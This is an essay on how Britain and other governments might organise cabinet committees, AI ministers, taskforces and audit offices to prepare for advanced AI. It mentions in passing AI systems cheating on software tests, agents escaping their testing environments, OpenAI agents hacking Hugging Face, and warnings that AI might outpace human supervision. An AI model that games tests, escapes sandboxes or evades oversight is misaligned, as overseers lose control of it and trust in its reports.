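# New government bodies for advanced AI: councils, ministers, taskforces and independent offices

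## Why governments are considering new bodies for advanced AI

Advanced AI means AI systems at or beyond the present frontier, including any that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Several governments are deciding whether to prepare for it through existing departments or through a new body at the top of the executive branch. The proposals include a council under the head of government, a minister for AI, a taskforce with its own money, and an independent office that audits how ready departments are. Some people think any new body would be a mistake. Britain has the fullest set of proposals and has begun to act on them. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that he would chair a new AI cabinet committee. The announcement followed a warning letter from the AI Security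 Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

### How a cabinet government divides its work

In Britain, departments hold most of the government's money and legal powers. Acts of Parliament usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", which in practice means the cabinet minister who heads the relevant department. Parliament votes money to each department separately, and a senior civil servant in each is accountable to Parliament for the spending. One department therefore cannot give orders to another. When a problem involves several departments, ministers settle it in cabinet or, much more often, in a cabinet committee, a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government as if the cabinet had made them. A minister who disagrees with a decision must defend it in public or resign. Officials in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments,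 write the committee's papers and follow up on its decisions, but a department still has to carry them out.

A minister's rank helps determine whether they take part in cabinet discussions. A secretary of state heads a department and sits in cabinet; ministers of state rank below, followed by parliamentary under-secretaries. Kanishka Narayan went from the lowest of these ranks to the highest within a year. In March 2026 he was answering questions about frontier AI risk as a parliamentary under-secretary in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. By September Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table, which Burnham believed had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported. Such a seat gives a minister a say in cabinet discussions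 but does not by itself provide a budget or a legal power.

A few hundred people work at 10 Downing Street, compared with tens of thousands in the largest departments, and few statutes give the prime minister any power by name. The prime minister's power comes from hiring and firing ministers, setting the cabinet's agenda, and being able to reorganise departments, usually without a new Act of Parliament. Public bodies at arm's length from departments, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, make their own day-to-day decisions. Ministers generally need Parliament's consent to abolish a body whose duties are set out in an Act, but they can close other bodies with an announcement.

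The American constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and cabinet members can advise the president but not outvote him or her. A council that could bind every minister in Britain would therefore only be advisory in the United States. The president has a much larger personal staff than a prime minister and can install a coordinator in the White House by executive order. But Congress, which the president might not control, creates and funds departments, and the Senate confirms the people who run them.

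### What advanced AI asks of that structure

Departments cope well with a problem that clearly belongs to one of them, but problems involving AI can require several to respond. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, though the investigation was still under way, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. The ministry began its own review, the head of the civil service had to commission a check of every department's defences, and ministers promised to amend a bill that covers health, energy and water companies. Job losses, misuse of AI in biology and AI systems that escape human control would each involve a different set of departments.

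Much of the expertise is outside government. In *The UK foundation models opportunity*, Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023), members of an official advisory body, warned that the cost of building the largest models had left a few big companies leading the technology, and that the state risked a gap it would find harder to close each year. The problem is worse for Britain because most of those companies are American. AISI tests new models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it said in a published letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. By October AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan acknowledged that this access might not last, saying that a country that relies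 on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Another reason is the speed of AI progress. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to Burnham's predecessor Keir Starmer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of the technology compared with that of governments kept her up at night. The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. METR records how long people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, gives a model the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds about half the time. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March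 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The last of those figures is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for setting an upper bound. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more, so METR treats measurements in that range as unstable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

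Officials can also get the dates wrong. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, hoped that departments would use its scenarios as a shared baseline, but its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) dates the 4-minute figure to March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out. This looks like a mistake, and it makes progress seem faster. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings, which is one every three months over the 23 months from March 2024, rather than one every four to five months over the 35 months from GPT-4's release.

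METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, gave a task length of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Those numbers are second-hand, so they deserve some caution, and they concern work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cited MIT Technology Review. Ministers should probably take "a week of work" to mean a week of well-specified programming rather than a week of a policy official's work.

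AI progress also appears to be speeding up on two other measures. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models' scores on its own version of a public index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Human researchers still directed the work, so this was not yet recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, and that Anthropic had not released the models behind it.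 A government that waited for public releases would therefore not have seen those models.

Official opinion has also come to take the worst outcomes much more seriously. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that in 2018 a House of Lords committee thought many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and its real risks were mundane. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science warned of "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. In one of its five scenarios for 2030, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and some systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. The Office did not assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios.

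### Planning without probabilities

Leaving out the likelihoods was a choice of method. Planners usually rank dangers by multiplying the likelihood of each by the harm it would do. This works for what the American economist Frank Knight called "risk". In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he reserved that word for cases where one can calculate the odds, as with dice, or estimate them from many similar cases, as a fire insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count.

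In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King distinguish resolvable from radical uncertainty. Uncertainty is resolvable if one can look up the answer or describe the possible outcomes with a known probability distribution. The rest is radical, meaning that nobody can fully list the possible outcomes or give them well-founded probabilities. The Government Office for Science uses the term "deep uncertainty" to mean much the same thing.

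Ranking risks by multiplying probability by harm is unreliable when informed people disagree widely about the probability. Suppose an event would kill a million people, and informed estimates of its yearly probability range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The expected loss then ranges from 10 to 10,000 lives a year, so the event could rank near the bottom of the list or near the top, depending on whose estimate is used. The method also gives no weight to events that nobody has thought of.

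An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preparations did not allow for a virus spread by people without symptoms. Flu may well have been the most likely pandemic, but the plan still failed because its measures suited flu and carried over badly to a similar threat. The paper also notes that the British government's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that it judges rarer than once in 100,000 years, which could exclude much of what people fear from advanced AI.

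Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that people can be treated as if they attached a probability to every conceivable event. AI researchers do offer such probabilities. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, LBC reported. A minister would be foolish to ignore that estimate, but it is Hubinger's belief and isn't based on a record of similar cases. Nor can a department use it to work out whom to train or which legal power it lacks.

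Planners can instead use an approach sometimes called "monitor and adapt", forms of which Dutch flood engineers and American defence planners already use. They write a set of deliberately varied scenarios and look for measures that help in many of them or protect against the worst at low cost. They favour steps that keep later choices open, and they agree in advance on signposts, which are observable changes that would make them revise the plan. Watching for signposts is part of horizon scanning, which the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* describes as "gathering intelligence about the future".

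Mengesha and colleagues criticise the government's scenarios for describing possible worlds without saying what the state would need to be able to do in them. They listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a library of scenarios. All but one of the 13 required preparation before the crisis began. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The evidence is thin, because the team did the rating itself, at most twice per item, and says the ranking is tentative. The team also concedes that leaving out probabilities does not remove judgements about likelihood, since whoever picks the scenarios implicitly decides which possibilities count. I still find it hard to dismiss the finding about advance preparation.

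 Nobody in Britain has the named job of working out, across departments, what the state must be able to do about AI.

### The AI Council and the Office for AI

Britain had earlier bodies that might have taken on that job. The AI Council, which the government set up in 2019, was a committee of 19 outside experts from companies such as BT and DeepMind, from universities and from public bodies, led by the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub. Its role was to advise, and it had no basis in an Act of Parliament. Two secretaries of state confirmed its members, according to the UK government's *AI Council* page.

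At an ordinary meeting of the AI Council on 26 April 2023, the minister, Viscount Camrose, thanked members for their input into a white paper on AI regulation published the month before. An official took them through it, and they offered views on data, intellectual property and international engagement, according to the minutes (AI Council, 2023). Some of the advice was good. In December 2022 the Council had urged ministers to build national capability in large language models, and the next spring Lawrence and colleagues used a briefing to ask for a "proving ground" to test models before deployment; AISI now does similar testing.

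The UK's AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. Its members' terms were ending, and the department promised to replace it with a wider group of expert advisers, according to the UK government's *AI Council* (2023) notice of 7 July. In late October a minister, Paul Scully, was still telling Parliament that the department "will be establishing" that group, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). Ministers also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another early body. Its interim chair, Neil Lawrence, said "there was no conversation with me" beforehand, Computer Weekly reported. By then the government had turned its attention to a new AI taskforce and given it £100 million.

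The Office for AI was a team of civil servants who oversaw the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan from 2021, and served as the Council's secretariat. It is now part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate. The Office for Artificial Intelligence explained that AI had become so central to the department's work that the government would no longer maintain a separate brand. That is a reasonable argument, and the policy work continued. But before the ten-year plan ended, outsiders lost a named office they could hold accountable for it.

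### Four questions for comparing designs

Titles are a poor guide to what a body can do, as the word "council" shows. Four questions do better.

1. Who gets the information? Companies know first what their unreleased models can do, and Britain's access to those models rests on voluntary agreements. A body also needs staff who can understand what they are told, and a route to ministers that does not take months.
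2. Who can decide? The AI Council could only recommend. A cabinet committee can bind ministers, but the money and the legal powers stay with departments.
3. Who checks? Officials who write a preparedness plan have some reason to mark it kindly. Someone else needs to see the evidence and publish an opinion, including when the answer embarrasses the prime minister.
4. What survives a change of government? The AI Council did not need an election to finish it off: the same party held office from its first meeting to its last. An Act of Parliament gives a body more protection, at the price of making it slower to redesign when the technology changes.

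## A council chaired by the head of government

In June 2025 Policy Exchange, a London think tank with close ties to the Conservative Party, published a 107-page plan for rebuilding the top of British government around AI. *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025) argued that the country's political, bureaucratic and regulatory structures did not match the speed, scale and scope of technological change. It said that small reforms were no longer enough and that Britain risked falling behind economically and geopolitically without bigger ones. "Superintelligence" strictly means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The plan called for the state to start reorganising before such systems arrived.

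William Hague, the former Conservative leader, wrote the plan's foreword. City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* listed endorsements from Simon Case, who had led the civil service as cabinet secretary until the previous December; Oliver Dowden, a former deputy prime minister; and Kanishka Narayan, then a Labour backbencher. Dowden's support is weaker evidence than it looks because de Minckwitz used to be his chief of staff, as Policy Exchange's *Ed de Minckwitz* records. Case's support counts for more because he had spent four years trying to get departments to work together. By July 2026, Narayan was the AI minister and attending cabinet.

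### The Superintelligence Council

Under the design, each department would have its own AI minister, those ministers would sit on a Superintelligence Council, and an Office for Superintelligence would advise public bodies and audit the government's readiness. De Minckwitz also wanted compulsory AI training for senior officials. He built on recommendations by Matt Clifford, who advised Downing Street on AI.

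According to City AM, the prime minister would set up the Council, its members would be ministers of state, and it would have to produce rolling five-year and ten-year strategy plans. City AM did not report who would chair it.

A government with a rolling plan revises it at intervals, usually every year. It drops the year that has passed and adds a new one at the end, so the plan always covers the same number of years ahead. Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021 was a fixed ten-year plan, and ChatGPT came out in its second year. A rolling plan would have made it easier to adapt, though a yearly revision may still be too slow. METR's latest estimate is reportedly that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold between annual revisions.

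Some preparations, such as power stations and grid connections, need a ten-year plan because they can take most of a decade, and no department will begin one based on a six-month plan. The two horizons therefore make sense for such spending, provided the Council also agrees in advance which events would make it reopen the plan early.

The membership looks like the weakest part of the design. A minister of state answers to a secretary of state, who can overrule them. Suppose the Council agreed that every department should be able to run its most important services for a month without its usual computer systems. The health department's AI minister could support this and then fail to get the money from the health secretary, who also has waiting lists to deal with. A council of perhaps twenty middle-ranking ministers could share information and write plans, but it would have trouble making a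 department do something its own head did not want to do.

### The case for the prime minister in the chair

Putting the prime minister in charge would fix much of that. Suppose an AI company offers to build a large data centre in Britain and let officials test its next model early, in return for a fast grid connection and a promise of light regulation. The business department wants the investment. The energy department has promised the same electricity to a battery factory, the security agencies want better protection for the model than the company is offering, and the Treasury does not want to pay for any of it.

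Ministers can all be doing their jobs and still disagree about AI. Their officials can negotiate for months, and often agree on wording that leaves the hardest point unresolved. An AI minister can convene the other ministers but cannot give them orders. Only the prime minister can end the argument by picking a side, and the ministers involved will probably go along because he can sack any of them. A minister who loses can ask the full cabinet to reconsider, but the prime minister chairs that too.

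A prime minister's interest also changes how officials prepare for a meeting. When a subject is going to the prime minister, each department has to send a paper that its secretary of state can defend, so the department's top official will make sure that somebody capable writes it. If a junior minister asked for the same paper, the job might go to a team with several more urgent deadlines. Officials also record in the minutes who promised what, and those promises come up again at the next meeting.

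Heads of government also find it easier to get information from companies. Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on Saturday 28 November 2026. According to 10 Downing Street, he asked what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were about its pace. These calls are worth having, but company leaders have products to sell and want to influence the rules, so a prime minister needs someone who can check what they say.

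The design takes up a lot of the prime minister's limited time. If a committee needs its chair for every decision, its work stops whenever there is a war, a budget or a leadership challenge. Ministers may also send up questions they could have settled themselves. And because it is hard to contradict a prime minister in front of colleagues, the chair's authority could suppress the disagreement that the meeting is meant to bring out.

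### Britain's AI Cabinet Committee

Burnham was not an obvious person to chair a committee on AI. He had said little about it when he took office on 20 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) said he might be less vocal on technology than his predecessor, Keir Starmer. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he later admitted he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet" and was now extremely relieved that he had.

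A series of warnings and one large incident, the November cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), seem to have changed his mind. Burnham said payments were continuing and there was no evidence of stolen personal data, according to LBC. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the authorities had not worked out who was behind the attack.

Burnham cited the speed and nature of the attackers' actions as evidence that they had used AI tools. That is suggestive but far from conclusive, because ordinary automated attacks are also fast. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Without the totals, this is hard to interpret. Attacks may have risen sharply, or victims may have become better at spotting AI or more willing to blame it.

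AISI's warning reached Burnham on Sunday 29 November, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). Their main conclusion, which they stressed was very uncertain, was that AI might improve faster than people's means of supervising it if development carried on as it was. They also did not know whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. Burnham read the main conclusion out to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026), the Labour MP who had asked him about AI, published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

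The directors were firmer about safety techniques, writing that present ones have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, The Straits Times reported. They also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might become available only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which was relaying Politico. This warning is a good argument for having a decision-making body ready in advance, because if the directors are right, a government that waits for proof would still be deciding who is in charge after self-improvement had begun.

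When a leader delivers such warnings, the press can mistake the leader's own comments for expert findings. After reading from the letter, Burnham added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript published by Byrne shows that those were his own words, but by the end of the day the Reuters report in The Straits Times had attributed them to AISI. His comment was less cautious than what the experts had written.

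At the same hearing Burnham announced the AI Cabinet Committee. 10 Downing Street said that Burnham will chair the new committee, which deals only with AI, and that its purpose is "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement named no other members, included no meeting timetable, and did not specify which officials would write the committee's papers. The table compares the committee with de Minckwitz's proposal.

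| | Superintelligence Council (proposed in June 2025) | AI Cabinet Committee (announced in November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Not in City AM's account | The prime minister |
| Other members | An AI minister of state from each department | Not in the announcement |
| Duties | Produce rolling five-year and ten-year plans | Unlock AI's opportunities and manage it safely |
| Authority | Depends on its legal form and on who attends | Its decisions bind ministers, as with any cabinet committee |
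| Outside check | An Office for Superintelligence would audit readiness | None in the announcement |

Burnham's committee has a clearly stronger chair than the proposed Council. The proposal is more demanding in every other respect, because the announcement does not require the committee to produce a plan or accept outside review. Much depends on who else attends. If the chancellor and the home secretary are members, the committee can settle most of the disputes that AI is likely to cause. If they send junior ministers instead, it will have some of the weaknesses of de Minckwitz's Council, unless the prime minister is willing to overrule absent colleagues.

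The committee does not appear to have its own money, which is normal for a cabinet committee. The Budget set aside £500 million for model testing, cyber defences that use AI, and the security of public services such as schools and hospitals. The last Spending Review had already provided £200 million. Downing Street's announcement mentions both sums but does not give the committee control of either. A prime minister can still use a cabinet committee to push the Treasury, but must persuade it each time.

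Burnham has people who could support the committee. In July the UK government announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* that the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet would contain a new AI Taskforce and take over responsibility for AISI. Patrick Vallance, who chairs the taskforce, reports directly to Burnham, while the taskforce reports to Narayan and the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo (Public Sector Executive). The taskforce is the natural candidate to write the committee's papers. But it is also responsible for carrying out the government's AI strategy and getting public services to use AI, so it would be briefing ministers on its own progress.

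There is also a risk that diplomacy will take up most of the committee's time, because a head of government is likely to prefer summits to contingency planning. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He set out four principles for it: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. These are mainly about what companies should do, and none covers whether a British department could keep working through an AI crisis. The reviews that Burnham ordered after the DWP attack partly address this, but they are about cyber defences and do not cover job losses or misuse of AI in biology.

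### The United States, Japan and South Korea

In September 2026 Donald Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force on social media. Its remit is hard to infer from its name, because an executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all contexts.

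Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, lists the leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Their job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The Force has no budget and no statutory authority.

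The council's lack of legal authority is partly offset by the powers its leaders hold in their other jobs. The FTC can demand documents from companies, and the personnel office shapes federal hiring. But those jobs also come with duties. Ferguson is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. A company's lawyers would surely hesitate to let engineers speak frankly about a dangerous model to a group that includes the man investigating the company. This is a serious defect because the council will need companies to volunteer what they know.

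Within days the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Clayton was chairing the group. Rubio said it planned to examine possible regulation, safeguards, and ways of getting more economic and strategic benefit from the technology, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026). He also said policymakers had to understand the advantages and dangers before deciding what role regulation should play. The Force also has much less technical help than Burnham does. America's equivalent of AISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, the Associated Press reported.

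Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 created an AI Strategic Headquarters inside the cabinet, with the prime minister as its head and every other minister as a member. The Headquarters drafts a national AI plan, which the cabinet then adopts. It can ask ministries, public agencies and local governments for documents and other help. The Act contains no fines for AI companies, so the Headquarters mostly has authority over other parts of the state.

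The Headquarters first met in September 2025 under Shigeru Ishiba, who had already announced his resignation. Sanae Takaichi replaced him in October, and her cabinet adopted the plan in December. The law required a plan, so the work continued despite this early change of leader. But both leaders came from the same party, so this is weak evidence of what a hostile successor would do.

In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol set up a National AI Committee in 2024 and chaired it himself. That December, parliament impeached him over his attempt to impose martial law, suspending his powers, and an acting president chaired a committee meeting the following February. The government went much of a year without an elected president chairing the committee. The next elected president, Lee Jae-myung, relaunched it in September 2025 as the National AI Strategy Committee, again with the president as chair.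 It brings ministers together with outside experts to decide on national policy, while the ministries keep the budgets and carry out the work.

### The record of the National Security Council

Britain has had a council of this kind since 2010. David Cameron created the National Security Council in May of that year, on his first full day as prime minister, and chaired its first meeting the same day. He wanted a more orderly process than the small, informal meetings where Tony Blair had decided much of his policy on Iraq. The Council is a cabinet committee of senior ministers. Intelligence and military chiefs attend when needed, and a National Security Adviser runs its secretariat in the Cabinet Office.

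Under David Cameron, the UK's National Security Council met about once a week while Parliament was sitting and made substantive decisions. In August 2013 it agreed unanimously to back a military response to the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons. MPs voted the proposal down the next day, by 285 to 272. A prime minister's council could therefore bind every minister but still fail to deliver a policy that needed Parliament's approval.

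The closest parallel to AI is probably the argument over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Ministers had to decide whether it could supply equipment for Britain's 5G networks, and the decision affected intelligence, trade, the cost of mobile services, and relations with both Washington and Beijing. The Council discussed it in April 2019 under Theresa May. Someone leaked the discussion to a newspaper, and May sacked her defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, who denied being the source. In January 2020, under Boris Johnson, the Council finally allowed Huawei a limited role. It reversed that decision in July after new American sanctions, and told operators to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

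So the Council could impose a costly decision on several departments and an entire industry. But even with the prime minister as chair, it took nine months to reach the first decision, then changed it within six months. That is slow if AI capabilities double every four or five months. Much of the delay came from a change of prime minister.

The Council has a poorer record on slow-moving problems. In 2012 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained that the Council had not discussed what either the eurozone crisis or Scottish independence might mean for national security. Both were large, plausible and some way off, but ministers spent their time on Libya and Afghanistan instead. A subcommittee on threats, hazards and resilience was supposed to look further ahead, and in February 2017 it agreed a programme of work on pandemic flu. The government dropped it in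 July 2019, when Johnson took office and Brexit took up most of Whitehall's attention, about six months before Covid arrived. Keeping the subcommittee might not have changed much, because its plans followed flu so closely. But dropping it set a worrying precedent for a committee whose most useful work would be on things that have not happened yet.

Later prime ministers changed the Council to suit themselves, and none of the changes needed a vote in Parliament. In 2021 the same parliamentary committee found that Johnson planned to spend about two-thirds less time in Council meetings than had been normal before the pandemic, and leave more of the work to meetings chaired by other ministers. The committee thought this suggested a casual attitude to national security. In September 2022 Liz Truss folded the Council into a broader committee on foreign policy and security, and Rishi Sunak brought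 it back within weeks of replacing her.

There is also some evidence that a prime minister in the chair makes dissent harder. In its 2016 report on the intervention in Libya, the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee proposed that officials and military chiefs on the Council should be able to ask the prime minister for a formal direction before carrying out its decisions. Civil servants can already ask ministers for a written direction when they think spending is improper or bad value. The MPs wanted a similar record of disagreement over decisions about war. AISI's directors might want such a record too, if the AI Cabinet Committee told them to accept a company's assurances about a model they thought unsafe.

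Burnham's history with AI fits this pattern of leaders' attention coming and going. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the Financial Times thought the subject "largely peripheral" for him in July, and by the start of December he had "pledged to take personal charge" of it. The article also quoted Tom Ough of UnHerd, who complained that it had taken an attack on a department and a letter from AISI to get him "truly exercised". Interest prompted by a shock tends to fade, but almost all the capabilities that researchers have rated for an AI crisis needed preparation before the crisis started.

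### Secretariats and fixed meetings

Defenders of the design reply that a committee need not depend only on its chair's enthusiasm. A permanent secretariat keeps a list of upcoming subjects, asks departments for papers months ahead, and follows up on the actions ministers agreed at the last meeting. Scheduled meetings create deadlines whether or not AI is in the news. Under the National Security Council, senior civil servants from each department also meet regularly to settle the easier disagreements and define the harder ones for ministers. The prime minister then has to attend for an hour, but is not the only person keeping the subject on the agenda.

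The record partly supports this. The secretariat stayed in place when Truss dissolved the Council, so Sunak could restart the Council almost at once. But Johnson had the same secretariat and still planned to cut his time in the meetings, and the subcommittee on threats and hazards disappeared even though it had officials behind it. A good secretariat can keep a committee ready to work, but a prime minister who loses interest will eventually give the meeting time to someone else, even if officials keep sending papers.

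If the committee meets every month, a deputy will sometimes have to chair it, and departments will then lose their main reason for taking it more seriously than any other meeting. If it meets only when the prime minister is free, it will meet least in the busiest months. The sensible compromise is for a deputy to handle routine business and the prime minister to handle disputes between departments and a full review of preparations every few months. The deputy would need enough rank to settle small arguments, and everyone would need to know that the prime minister will back the deputy's decisions.

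A law offers firmer protection. Japan's, for example, requires a plan from whoever is in office. British prime ministers have usually resisted putting cabinet committees into statute because they want to be free to rearrange them. A much easier step would be for Burnham to publish his committee's meeting dates. The Cabinet Office normally publishes the members and terms of reference of cabinet committees but not when they meet, so a committee can stop meeting for a year without anyone outside noticing.

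## Ministers for AI

A prime minister can give an AI committee a few hours a month at best, so someone else has to do the work between its meetings. Two proposals for that job share the title "AI minister". One proposal is for a single senior minister who is responsible for AI across government. Andy Burnham gave Britain a version of this post in July 2026. The other, from Ed de Minckwitz's plan for Policy Exchange, is for every department to have its own AI minister.

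People who want a single minister worry that nobody is responsible for AI. They want a company that finds something alarming in an unreleased model to know whom to call, and they want someone in government whose job is to notice when two departments disagree about what to do. People who want a minister in every department argue that the centre of government knows too little about what each department does. For example, an AI minister in the Cabinet Office can't easily tell whether the state could pay benefits for a month without its usual computers, but a minister in the work and pensions department could find out.

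### What a minister can control

Control over spending is the hardest power for a minister to get. A British secretary of state decides how to spend the department's budget, within limits agreed with the Treasury, while junior ministers can only make proposals. Junior ministers also have little control over staff. Policy teams answer through their managers to the department's top official, and a junior minister directly runs little more than a private office of a few people who manage the diary and chase papers. A minister who leads on a bill has a large say in its contents, but colleagues must agree to the policy and a cabinet committee decides which bills get time in Parliament.

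Ministers also have rights to be consulted, which get less attention than budgets. Whitehall ministers use letters to settle many policies that affect several departments, in a process called a write-round. The minister in charge writes to the members of a cabinet committee, who then have a short time to object. Ministers who receive the letter can hold up a bad idea until someone fixes it, but others may not learn of the policy until the press reports it.

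An AI minister could have a stronger version of this right. For example, departments could need the minister's agreement before letting an AI system decide benefit claims or signing off their own contingency plans for an AI crisis. The Treasury already has a similar power over unusual spending, and the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and oversees the state's online services, has long checked departments' large technology purchases. The veto would require little money beyond the cost of a small expert staff. Departments would dislike it, mostly because it would effectively limit what they could do.

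### Britain's AI minister

Britain had AI ministers before Burnham, but they were junior ministers with other responsibilities. Viscount Camrose took the first such post in March 2023 and also covered intellectual property. Feryal Clark followed in July 2024 and also covered digital government. She made little impression on AI policy, according to Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*. Kanishka Narayan took over in September 2025 and was also responsible for online safety. Sifted reported that some critics thought this remit too wide.

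On 20 July 2026 Burnham removed online safety from the job, promoted Narayan by one rank to minister of state, and invited him to attend cabinet. LBC reported that Burnham, who had needed persuading, later credited Narayan with raising everyone's understanding of AI "far beyond where it was just a few months ago".

The benefit Burnham described was mainly education. Narayan is well placed to provide it because he worked in venture capital and ran Labour's technology policy before entering Parliament in 2024. A cabinet that understands AI will presumably make better decisions about it. But Burnham was praising his own appointee, and ministers were also learning from events in those months, such as OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from Narayan's presence.

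Kanishka Narayan works across two departments, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. In the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), he covers AI policy, data infrastructure, semiconductors, robotics, and the adoption of AI across the economy. In the Cabinet Office, he covers the AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, AISI, the use of AI in public services, and an AI Economics Institute shared with the Treasury.

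More senior ministers control the money behind that long list. Jonathan Reynolds runs BIST and Louise Haigh runs the Cabinet Office. *Kanishka Narayan*, an analysis by the political monitoring firm Dods Political Intelligence, notes that Narayan attends cabinet but is not a full member, and that he lacks a secretary of state's authority over a department. It cites Tom Skinner, a former special adviser, who feared that the AI minister would be more a "first mate" than a "captain". As chair of the AI Taskforce, Patrick Vallance has direct access to Burnham, which may weaken Narayan further.

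Narayan also does not control the existing checks on technology spending. When Burnham broke up DSIT, the technology department, GDS went to the culture department, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop criticises the changes for splitting the AI minister between two departments, neither of which has GDS or the government's own AI incubator. If the justice department wants to buy an AI system for the courts, the officials with the most experience of examining such purchases do not work for Narayan.

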